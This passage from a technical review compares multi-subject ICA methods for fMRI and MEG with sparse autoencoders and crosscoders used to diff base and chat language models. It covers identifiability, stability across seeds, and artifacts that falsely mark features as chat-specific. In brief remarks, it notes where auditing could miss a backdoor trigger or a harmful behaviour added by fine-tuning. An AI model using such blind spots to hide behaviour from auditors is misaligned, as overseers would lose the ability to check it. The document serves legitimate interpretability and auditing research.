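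To estimate the maps, MultiView ICA works with their inverses, $W_k = S_k^{-1}$. At each time point, it multiplies person $k$'s image $x_k$ by $W_k$ to get that person's version of the responses, and averages these over everyone to get $\bar{y}$. It then minimises the average over time of

$$-\sum_k \log|\det W_k| + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_k \| x_k W_k - \bar{y} \|^2 + f(\bar{y})$$

The logarithms stop the algorithm from shrinking all the responses to zero. The squared term penalises disagreement between people, and $f$ is low when the averaged responses fit a chosen non-Gaussian distribution. The right $\sigma$ and $f$ are unknown in practice, but Richard and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the true maps remain a stationary point even when both are wrong. An algorithm that starts at the true maps will therefore stay there, but one that starts elsewhere may not reach them. The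 function can have several local minima, so MultiView ICA starts from separate ICAs that have already been matched.

What the theorem guarantees also depends on how the data are reduced and on the film itself. MultiView ICA needs as many components as measurements, so the researchers first reduce each scan to $C$ dimensions, using SRM for fMRI. MultiView ICA then finds axes within the space that SRM produces, so it cannot recover a component that SRM has discarded. The theorem also assumes that the components are independent, which depends as much on the film as on the brain. If the director nearly always shows the speaker's face, the responses to faces and speech will not be independent, and the theorem does not guarantee that MultiView ICA will separate them.

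### Testing MultiView ICA

In their main simulation, Richard and colleagues created 10 datasets with 15 common sources and 1,000 samples. They drew the sources from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and gave every dataset random maps. They varied the noise from 0.01 to 10 and repeated each test 100 times. MultiView ICA had lower errors than the other methods they tried at every noise level. Since the data followed MultiView ICA's own model, this mainly confirms that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. In a second simulation, they added the noise to the measurements instead of the sources, and the methods differed little.

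The tests on real scans used four datasets: 16 people watching *Sherlock*, 19 listening to an audio version of *Forrest Gump*, 11 watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and 12 watching short clips. In the first test, the researchers learned everyone's maps from 80 percent of the recording sessions. For the remaining sessions, they estimated the common time courses from 80 percent of the people and used those time courses to predict the other people's scans. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, roughly the share of a voxel's variance that the prediction explains, averaged over the voxels that group ICA could predict.

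The second test was time-segment matching. The researchers left one person out, took nine consecutive time points from the average response of everyone else, and looked for the segment of the left-out person's response that correlated with them most strongly. The match counted as correct if it was the same moment of the film. Guessing would succeed in at most 0.5 percent of cases. With 20 components, the results were:

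| Dataset | Segments matched: SRM | Best other method | MultiView ICA | Prediction ($R^2$): SRM | MultiView ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 11.5% | 15.2% | 16.7% | 0.081 | 0.114 |
| *Forrest Gump* | 18.8% | 19.2% | 44.8% | 0.180 | 0.191 |
| *Raiders* | 26.5% | 38.1% | 40.8% | 0.138 | 0.144 |
| *Sherlock* | 49.3% | 60.7% | 87.3% | 0.164 | 0.161 |

Richard and colleagues describe the improvement in matching as consistent and substantial. It clearly is for *Forrest Gump* and *Sherlock*, but for the clips and *Raiders* the confidence intervals overlap with those of the best other method. In prediction, SRM was clearly behind on the clips, close behind on *Forrest Gump* and *Raiders*, and slightly ahead on *Sherlock*.

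SRM predicts well on the last three datasets, as one would expect if the two methods found much the same space, since predictions do not depend on the axes. Segment matching does not depend on them much either, because it correlates all the components at once, and rotating everyone's responses together leaves that correlation nearly unchanged. MultiView ICA's advantage therefore probably comes from something other than better axes, such as its ability to rescale components and use non-orthogonal maps. Neither test shows that a given component corresponds to something real in the brain.

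Two smaller experiments come closer to this. Some of the *Raiders* viewers' sessions repeated the film's first two scenes. Richard and colleagues tried to match segments from the two showings using one component at a time, so the results depended on the choice of axes. Among the three best components from each method, MultiView ICA's were the most accurate. One of them covered the language network and another a visual pathway.

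In the other experiment, the true signal was known. The researchers used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, to record from a plastic head with eight electrical sources inside. The sources all produced the same kind of 20 Hz signal from different places, so each could be treated as a separate subject with its own map. The researchers extracted 20 components and kept the one closest to the true signal. With only two recordings per source, the median error was 0.0045 for MultiView ICA, 0.073 for separate ICAs matched afterwards and 0.11 for group ICA. MultiView ICA can therefore recover one real signal from noisy measurements, although separating many overlapping brain responses is harder.

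### Shared ICA and Gaussian responses

Some brain responses may be close to Gaussian, and non-Gaussianity then gives little help in choosing the axes. Richard, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Independent Component Analysis for Multi-Subject Neuroimaging*, found that differences between people can do the job instead. Shared ICA has the same equation as MultiView ICA,

$$X_k = (A + N_k) S_k$$

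but the noise can have a different variance, $\sigma_{kn}^2$, for each person $k$ and component $n$. The common time courses have unit variance, and some or all of them may be Gaussian.

With at least three people, the components are unique up to order and sign on one condition. For any two Gaussian components, the list of noise variances across people must not be the same. The formula for rotated covariances explains why. Person $k$'s versions of two components have variances of $1 + \sigma_{k1}^2$ and $1 + \sigma_{k2}^2$. After a rotation by $\theta$, their covariance is

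$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_{k2}^2 - \sigma_{k1}^2)\sin 2\theta$$

and the model requires it to be zero for every person. Suppose one viewer is hard of hearing and has a noise variance of 0.5 for faces and 2 for speech. A 45-degree rotation would give this viewer a covariance of 0.75, which rules the rotation out for the whole group. One unusual person is enough. But if everyone's noise is equal for two Gaussian components, those components can still rotate freely.

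Whether the components are uniquely determined also depends on the number of people. With two people, one could double a component's time course in the first person and halve it in the second without changing the covariance between them. A third person prevents this, because the two scale factors in each of the three pairs must multiply to 1, which is only possible if all three factors are 1 or all are −1. For two people, Richard and colleagues prove a weaker result that needs a stricter condition on the noise and leaves each component's scale undetermined. For one person, Gaussian components are not identifiable.

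Even when the condition holds, an algorithm may need a lot of data to find the right axes. An older technique, multiset canonical correlation analysis, finds combinations of measurements whose time courses agree as closely as possible across people, and ranks them by how closely they agree. If two components agree almost equally well, a tiny error in the estimated covariances can mix them completely. The space that the components span is much more stable. One version of Shared ICA therefore uses the older technique to find the space, then chooses the axes that make the components as uncorrelated as possible within every person at once. A slower version also uses non-Gaussianity.

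Richard and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data with five subjects and four components:

| Components | Methods that separated them |
|---|---|
| All Gaussian, with different noise | Both versions of Shared ICA and MultiView ICA, as well as the older technique with enough data |
| All non-Gaussian, with equal noise | The slower version of Shared ICA, MultiView ICA and a form of group ICA |
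| Half of each kind | The slower version of Shared ICA reliably, MultiView ICA less so |

MultiView ICA partly succeeds with Gaussian components, even though its theorem does not cover them. On the four fMRI datasets, the slower version of Shared ICA predicted the scans of left-out subjects better than the other methods for every number of components tried. As with SRM, good predictions do not show that the axes are right.

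Neither the MultiView ICA theorem nor the Shared ICA theorem applies to crosscoders, because a crosscoder has many more features than activation dimensions.

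## Do repeated runs find the same components?

Identifiability theorems describe what unlimited data would determine. In practice, data are limited and an algorithm can stop at a poor solution, so researchers also need to know whether a second run would give the same components. Brain imaging researchers have routinely checked this for two decades. Interpretability researchers started checking more recently, and their results are much less reassuring.

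### ICASSO

*Icasso* (Himberg and Hyvärinen, 2003) introduced the usual check, which is to run ICA many times and look for components that keep coming back. Each run can start from a new random point, which tests the algorithm, or use a bootstrap sample (a random selection of the data, with replacement), which tests the effect of limited data. A run can also do both.

ICASSO measures the similarity of two components by the absolute value of their correlation $r_{ij}$, so the arbitrary sign does not matter. Hierarchical clustering then groups similar components from different runs, which deals with the arbitrary order. For a cluster $C$ with $n$ of the $N$ components from all runs, the quality index is

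$$I_q = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j \in C} |r_{ij}| - \frac{1}{n(N-n)}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \notin C} |r_{ij}|$$

If a cluster's members have an average correlation of 0.95 with one another and 0.05 with everything else, the index is 0.90. A perfect cluster scores 1. *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* explains that the component representing a cluster is its centrotype, the member most similar to all the others. *Symmetric data-driven fusion of diffusion tensor MRI* reports that most studies set a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9. That study ran ICA 500 times and examined only components with an index above 0.9.

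The formula compares each component with itself as well as with the others, so a component that appeared in only one run can form a cluster of one with an internal similarity of exactly 1. If it resembles nothing else, its index is close to 1 even though no other run reproduced it. Researchers should therefore check a cluster's size as well as its index.

With enough data, group ICA is highly repeatable. In *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, Wylie, Kronberg and colleagues (2021) applied ICASSO to resting scans of 1,084 people. They requested between 2 and 300 components, drawing 50 bootstrap samples of people for each number. The median stability index stayed above 0.95 throughout, although earlier studies with less data had advised against going beyond 70 components. A few components were unstable even when fewer components were requested, with the lowest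 index at 0.66 in the 30-component analysis.

### Choosing the number of components

ICA returns as many components as the researcher requests. When Wylie and colleagues requested two, one map combined visual and attention regions and the other combined control regions with parts of the default mode network. The somatomotor network, which handles touch and movement, was missing at two and three components, then appeared complete at four. At eight, the frontoparietal control network split into right and left halves, but only the right half appeared in the results. The left half returned at nine. The output can therefore omit a network that is present in the data.

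Networks split more when more components are requested. In *Functional Subdivision of Group-ICA Results of fMRI Data Collected during Cinema Viewing*, the area of one sensorimotor component from a 20-component analysis was divided among four components in a 58-component analysis. A network that is close to splitting also looks unstable, because it appears whole in some bootstrap samples and in parts in others. To allow for this, Wylie and colleagues averaged each component's index with those of its closest matches in the analyses with slightly fewer and slightly more components. This raised the lowest scores, but some components remained unstable.

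The number of components can also change a study's conclusion. In *Coupling of Action-Perception Brain Networks during Musical Pulse Processing*, Burunat, Tsatsishvili and colleagues (2017) scanned 18 musicians and 18 non-musicians listening to music, and looked for components whose activity tracked the clarity of the beat. The best matches covered both auditory and motor regions when the analysis used few components, but were mostly confined to auditory regions when it used many. Two published rules of thumb would have limited the analysis to about 35 or 70 components, while keeping 90 to 95 percent of the variance would have required several hundred. The researchers ran the analysis at every multiple of ten from 10 to 100 components rather than choosing one number.

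### Stable components can be wrong

Himberg and Hyvärinen demonstrated ICASSO on a two-minute MEG recording that contained several known disturbances, including a digital watch. The two most stable components were eye movements, the third was the heartbeat and the seventh was the watch. The fourth appeared in every run, but they did not know what it was. ICASSO finds signals that are clearly present in the data, including strong artefacts.

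An algorithm can also make the same mistake every time. If two networks overlap, spatial ICA will tend to produce maps that overlap too little in every run. *Snowball ICA* (Hu, Waters and colleagues, 2020) found in simulations that ICA can get the maps wrong even when asked for exactly the right number of components. An algorithm that always starts from the same point will give identical results on the same data, even if those results are poor.

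Comparing people is a stronger test than repeating one analysis, because two people's scans have separate noise. *Testing independent component patterns by inter-subject or inter-session consistency* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2013) presents a significance test for whether the same component appears in different people or sessions. Such a test can rule out components that arose by accident in one scan, but not those caused by eye movements, which everyone makes.

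### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features.

The Hungarian algorithm matched the features twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour instead, without requiring one-to-one pairs, gave almost the same proportion of shared features.

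On Pythia-160M, a small open model, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each and found that they shared 42 percent of their features. They then trained seven more. About 35 percent of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many SAEs were added. Many unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in another SAE was only 0.10. The absence of a feature from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

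Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 sparsity penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did. The L1 penalty grows with the total strength of the active features, while TopK limits only their number.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar effect of sparsity. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on the even smaller Pythia-70M, using three seeds, and called a feature stable if its decoder direction had a match of at least 0.7 in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64 percent of features were stable when 64 were active at a time, 56 percent when 128 were, and 3 percent when 256 were. As in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, every run used the same text in the same order, which probably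 made the features easier to match.

Lim and colleagues also tried to predict stability from a single run. The best predictor was crowding, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Crowded features were more stable, the opposite of what they had expected. A classifier using crowding and five other easily computed statistics ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87 percent of the time. This could help an auditor who can train only one dictionary, although the classifier did worse than chance on GPT-2 until they rescaled the statistics for that model.

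*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the unstable features lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur across seeds, so they are not simply noise. This resembles the shared response model, where the data determine the space but not the axes. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. That is only partly reassuring for an auditor, because a backdoor's trigger phrase could also be a rare surface pattern.

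### Consistency as a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should treat consistency across runs as a priority and report it routinely. If features change from run to run, nobody can replicate an explanation built on them, and researchers have to label each new dictionary from scratch. Their measure comes from the ICA literature. For two dictionaries of $d$ features with unit-length directions $a_i$ and $a'_i$, it is the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching $\pi$:

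$$\frac{1}{d}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d} |a_i \cdot a'_{\pi(i)}|$$

Features from repeated runs of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average similarity of about 0.80. Features that were active more often were more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.96 in the most active group and 0.51 in the least active.

In these experiments TopK was among the most consistent designs and the standard L1 version was less consistent, which seems to contradict Paulo and Belrose. Song and colleagues attribute the 30 percent figure to standard SAEs, but it came from a TopK SAE. The studies also measured consistency differently. One used an average, which gives credit for near misses, and the other counted only matches above a threshold. Song and colleagues chose the settings that made each design most consistent, and their standard SAEs had many rarely active features, which tend to match poorly. The ranking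 of the designs probably depends on these details.

A decomposition can be useful without being unique. Someone who wants to steer a model may need only one feature that works, but an auditor who compares models depends more on consistency.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, try to improve consistency by tying the two halves of the SAE together. Standard training often leaves a feature's encoder vector $e$ nearly perpendicular to its decoder direction $d$. Aligned training keeps $e \cdot d = 1$ by defining the encoder vector as

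$$e = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\, d$$

where training can choose $a$ freely. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 features, aligned SAEs from different seeds resembled one another more closely than standard ones throughout training.

Some of these gains are not genuine. Brzozowski and Chung report that Archetypal SAEs, another proposed remedy, appeared stable only because all runs had the same starting point. Paulo and Belrose suspect that an earlier study matched features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 so well partly because all the SAEs had the same seed.

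### What the theorems guarantee

The standard ICA theorem does not apply to a dictionary with more features than activation dimensions, because such a dictionary has no inverse. Even if every direction were known exactly, infinitely many codes would give the same activations. Extensions of ICA can determine the directions in this case, but they still assume independent sources, and features of text are often dependent. For example, a feature for Paris will tend to be active near one for France.

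Sparsity can make each activation vector's code unique even when the dictionary has more directions than dimensions and so can't be inverted. For example, with the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) in two dimensions, no activation vector has more than one code if only one feature can be active at a time. If two can be active, the vector (2, 1) could be 2 of the first direction plus 1 of the second, or 1 of the first plus 1.41 of the third.

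The *spark condition* excludes such cases. A dictionary $D$, with directions as columns, satisfies it at sparsity $k$ if two different codes $f$ and $f'$ with at most $k$ active features never give the same activations:

$$Df = Df' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

This means any $2k$ directions must be linearly independent, so $k$ cannot exceed half the number of activation dimensions. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so Lim and colleagues' least stable setting, with 256 active features, is at this limit.

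Checking every set of directions in a large dictionary is impractical. An easier test is incoherence, which means that the directions are nearly perpendicular. If $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, the spark condition holds whenever

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big)$$

Even with a largest cosine of 0.1, this guarantees uniqueness for only five active features, while SAEs often use dozens.

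Unique codes for a known dictionary do not yet make the dictionary itself unique. For that, Song and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem. It proves that there is a set of

$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

codes with the following property. If two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce the resulting activations exactly with at most $k$ active features, they are the same up to order and scale. For 16 features with three active, the formula gives 940,800 examples. In a simulation of that size, Song and colleagues' TopK SAE recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97 from only 50,000 examples, so the full number is not always necessary. But for 8,192 features with 64 active, as in Lim and colleagues' experiment, it is about $10^{324}$, and they trained on a billion tokens. Other theorems need far fewer examples but make stronger assumptions, such as incoherent directions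 and features that combine more or less at random.

Real SAEs also fail to reproduce activations exactly, and nobody knows how many features a model has. Song and colleagues simulated dictionaries that were too large and too small. With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, the SAE recovered the true directions well (0.95), but two runs agreed less (0.77) because each could choose different near-duplicates. With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, recovery (0.75) and agreement (0.60) were both low. One dictionary can have both problems, because common concepts get more features than necessary and rare ones get too few.

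### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models, the features that mattered most to the model were less likely than others to reappear in another run. In GPT-2, they ranked features by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. Of the top 50, 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

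The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions on certain tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). A feature pointing along this direction, $v$, can reproduce the signal. But so can two features at 60 degrees to it:

$$d_1 = 0.5v + 0.87u \qquad d_2 = 0.5v - 0.87u \qquad d_1 + d_2 = v$$

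Here $u$ can be any perpendicular direction, so different seeds can give different pairs. Removing $d_1$ does a lot of damage because nothing then cancels the $u$ in $d_2$, so both features look important.

TopK allows either solution as long as it does not use too many features. An L1 penalty favours the single feature, whose strength is 1, over the pair, whose strengths add up to 2. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6 to 95 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing PC1 before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent in the affected models.

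This may help explain why L1 SAEs were more stable in Paulo and Belrose's tests. However, the features that together rebuild PC1 make up only about 1 percent of a dictionary. Removing PC1 made the most important features repeatable, but the repeat rate for the whole dictionary remained between 44 and 68 percent.

### Whether joint training narrows the solutions

Training on several models could make features easier to identify, much as one unusual viewer can determine the axes for everyone in Shared ICA. Suppose two features have directions with a cosine of 0.8 in one model and 0 in another, and all the directions have the same length. Concatenating each feature's two directions gives vectors with a cosine of 0.4, so the features are easier to tell apart. If the second model is a copy of the first, the cosine stays at 0.8.

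A direct test would therefore compare a crosscoder trained on two different sets of activations with one trained on two identical copies. Delisle and Tan did this while studying massive activations. They trained crosscoders with 8,192 features on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, using three seeds for each. The table gives the percentage of features that recurred in another run:

| Pair of activations | Top 50 | Top 50, PC1 removed | All features | All features, PC1 removed |
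|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of layer 12 | 2.7 | 91.3 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| Two copies, with PC1 doubled in one | 3.7 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 66.6 |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7 | 93.0 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| Layer 12 at two training checkpoints | 2.7 | 93.0 | 69.7 | 66.4 |

Joint training did not make the most important features reproducible across runs. An auditor who examined the 50 features that contributed most to a standard crosscoder's reconstruction would have been looking almost entirely at features that depended on the random seed. Removing the first principal component from both inputs fixed most of this problem.

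Across the whole dictionary, using two layers instead of two copies raised the share of recurring features by about five percentage points, whether or not PC1 was removed. This may be because layer 16 has features that are easier to recover. Training a crosscoder on two copies of layer 16 could test this. Using two checkpoints raised the share by three points, but the gain disappeared once PC1 was removed. All these activations came from one model or an earlier checkpoint of it, and unrelated models might constrain the features more because their directions differ more. Even in the best case here, more than a quarter of the features did not recur when only the seed changed.

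## A base model and its chat version: features wrongly called new

Most model diffing so far compares a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the chat version that developers make by training it further. This should be an easy case, because fine-tuning probably adds or changes only a few features. A crosscoder trained on such a pair appears to find a small set of new features, but many of them are also in the base model.

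### The crosscoder and its penalty

Let $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$ be the two models' activations on token $x$. The encoder combines both to give each feature $j$ a single strength:

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\big)$$

Each model $m$ then has its own decoder directions $d_j^m$ and its own offset $b^m$:

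$$\hat{h}^m(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^m + b^m$$

In the version that Lindsey and colleagues introduced, training minimises the average over tokens of

$$\sum_m \|h^m(x) - \hat{h}^m(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder directions. Lindsey and colleagues could instead have penalised the length of the single vector formed by joining them, as an ordinary SAE on the concatenated activations would. Suppose a feature's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1. Keeping the base direction adds 0.1 to the sum of lengths, but only 0.005 to the length of the joined vector. The sum therefore pushes a short direction towards zero much more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues chose it partly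 for this reason, since they wanted to find features specific to one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that penalising the length of the joined vector produces no exclusive features.

To sort the features, researchers use the relative decoder norm, which Jiralerspong and Bricken write as a share:

$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}$$

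A feature with a value near 0.5 contributes about equally to both models. A feature with a value near 1 contributes almost only to the chat model, and one with a value near 0 contributes almost only to the base model.

### One million features on Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, using one million features. The relative decoder norms formed three clear groups. Almost all the features were shared, and each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features. Some of the base model's exclusive features responded to conversations with an assistant that behaved in ways Claude's training discourages, which is the kind of difference one would hope to find. But they picked these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

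Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. About 225 of their crosscoder's 16,384 features were specific to the chat model, and about 60 were specific to the base model.

The uninterpretable features could represent real changes that nobody has understood yet. They could also be artifacts of the method, in which case the three groups are weaker evidence about fine-tuning than they seem.

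### Two ways to lose a base direction

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the crosscoder method was responsible for many of the features that seemed new in the chat version. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It produced 53,569 shared features, 1,437 base-only features and 3,176 chat-only features. Their slightly different formula for the relative norm counts a feature as chat-only if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

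Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which the L1 penalty can remove a base direction even though the base model has the concept. They call one of them *Complete Shrinkage*. Suppose that whenever a concept is active, it contributes an amount $t$ to a model's activations. If the crosscoder reconstructs an amount $c$, the loss for that model is

$$(t - c)^2 + \lambda c$$

which is lowest at $c = t - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $t$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a contribution of 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.7, and a contribution of 0.25 in the base model shrinks to nothing. The feature's relative norm is then exactly 1, although the concept is a quarter as strong in the base model as in the chat model. The missing quarter ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

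The other is *Latent Decoupling*, where the crosscoder describes one concept with two exclusive features. Suppose both models represent refusing a request by the same direction, of length 1. The concept is active in both models on 80 tokens, in the chat model alone on another 20, and in the base model alone on 20 more. One accurate description has a shared feature for the 80 tokens and an exclusive feature for each set of 20. Another has only a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each active on 100 tokens. Leaving out the factor $\lambda$, they compare as follows:

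| | One shared and two exclusive features | Two exclusive features |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries | 3 | 2 |
| Total L1 penalty | 200 | 200 |
| Total number of activations | 120 | 200 |

Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same penalty. The second also frees a dictionary entry, so a crosscoder with a limited dictionary may well learn that one. An auditor would then see a new refusal feature in the chat model, although only 20 of its 100 activations are new. As with overlapping brain networks, the constraint has moved a difference from one factor to the other, here from timing to the decoders.

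To look for Decoupling, Minder and colleagues compared the chat directions of the chat-only features with the base directions of the base-only features. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, so the models seem to use some concepts on different occasions. In other pairs, the features were active in many of the same contexts, as one would expect if the crosscoder had split a shared feature.

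### Latent Scaling

Decoder lengths cannot reveal these errors, so Minder and colleagues go back to the activations. Their test, Latent Scaling, takes a chat-only feature with its strengths and its chat direction, and asks what multiple of it best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_x f_j(x)^2}$$

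The same fit to the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the result of the test is the ratio

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both models. When a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, $\beta$ is that strength multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active. The chat-only refusal feature in the example is active on 100 tokens, and the concept is present in the base model on 80 of them, so the ratio is 0.8.

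Two variants of the ratio separate the causes. The reconstruction ratio replaces each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. A high value indicates Decoupling, in which other features supply the concept to the base model. The error ratio replaces the activations with the reconstruction error, leaving the feature itself out of the reconstruction. In the Shrinkage example, the error ratio is 0.25 because a quarter of the concept remains in the base model's error. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as truly chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2.

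Of the 3,176 chat-only features, 2,132 (67.1 percent) were false by a simpler criterion, a ratio above 0.6. Only 13 had ratios below 0.2. Many features fell in between, so the proportion counted as false depends heavily on the threshold. The reconstruction ratios of chat-only features overlapped considerably with those of shared features, and some error ratios reached about 0.5, so both problems occur in practice. The most affected features were the hardest to interpret. This may explain some of the uninterpretable features in the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison, although nobody has published the same test on that crosscoder.

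As an independent check, Minder and colleagues also tested a crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained with a much smaller dictionary. Its error ratios were even higher. About 18 percent of its chat-only features had ratios within the range that covers 95 percent of shared features.

### BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder without the L1 penalty. It uses BatchTopK, which processes $n$ tokens at a time and keeps the $nk$ activations with the highest values of

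$$f_j(x)\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

and sets the rest to zero. An average token therefore has $k$ active features, but some have more and others fewer. Once a feature is among those kept, a longer base direction costs nothing, so there is no pressure to shrink it to zero. BatchTopK also discourages Decoupling, because the number of activations is limited. In the refusal example, two exclusive features use 200 activations where the more accurate description needs 120.

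The table shows how many features each crosscoder assigned to the fine-tuned model alone, and what percentage of them had a ratio above 0.6:

| Models compared | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
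| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK is clearly more reliable than the L1 version on the three chat models. Many features just below the cutoff were also largely chat-specific, so BatchTopK's shorter lists don't mean that it missed most of the real differences. On Gemma, it found 301 features with ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 version.

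In the last two rows, BatchTopK made no false attributions, as Minder and colleagues report, but only because it made no attributions at all. An auditor who relied on decoder norms would have concluded that medical training had added nothing, although Latent Scaling found 13 features with ratios below 0.2 in the same crosscoder. This is a serious limitation because narrow fine-tuning can also introduce a harmful behaviour.

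To test whether the exclusive features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added sets of them to the base model's activations:

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared its predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. If the features in $S$ matter, adding them should bring the predictions closer together. They took the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 features with the highest relative norms. Near the start of a response, where the base and chat models differ most, adding the upper half of this list closed 50 percent of the gap, and adding the lower half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half, but ranking the same features by Latent Scaling did identify the influential ones. This is good evidence for Latent Scaling because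 the test uses the model's predictions rather than another measure of fit.

Many of BatchTopK's exclusive features were easy to interpret. One is active when the user says something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Several concern different reasons for refusing. When the researchers steered the chat model with a feature for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, it replied at first that it could not give instructions because cheesemaking required special knowledge and safety precautions. When they steered it with a feature for stereotypes, it warned about harmful stereotypes before answering.

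About 40 percent of the exclusive features were active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on only those tokens closed as much of the gap as adding the more chat-specific half of the features, or slightly more. Much of what chat training changes therefore seems to be concentrated on these tokens, and a crosscoder trained on text without them, like the one by Kissane and colleagues, may miss a lot of it.

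Even the BatchTopK crosscoder left out much of the difference in behaviour. Over whole responses, all its features together closed 59 percent of the gap, and its reconstruction error contained at least as much of the relevant information. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) got better results with a simpler method, an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations, $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$. It closed 88 percent of the gap, against 60 percent for the crosscoder, and a version with only 2,304 features still closed 82 percent. They doubt that crosscoders should be the default tool for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. Subtraction would not work for unrelated models, though, because it requires the two models' dimensions to correspond.

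### Competition for dictionary entries

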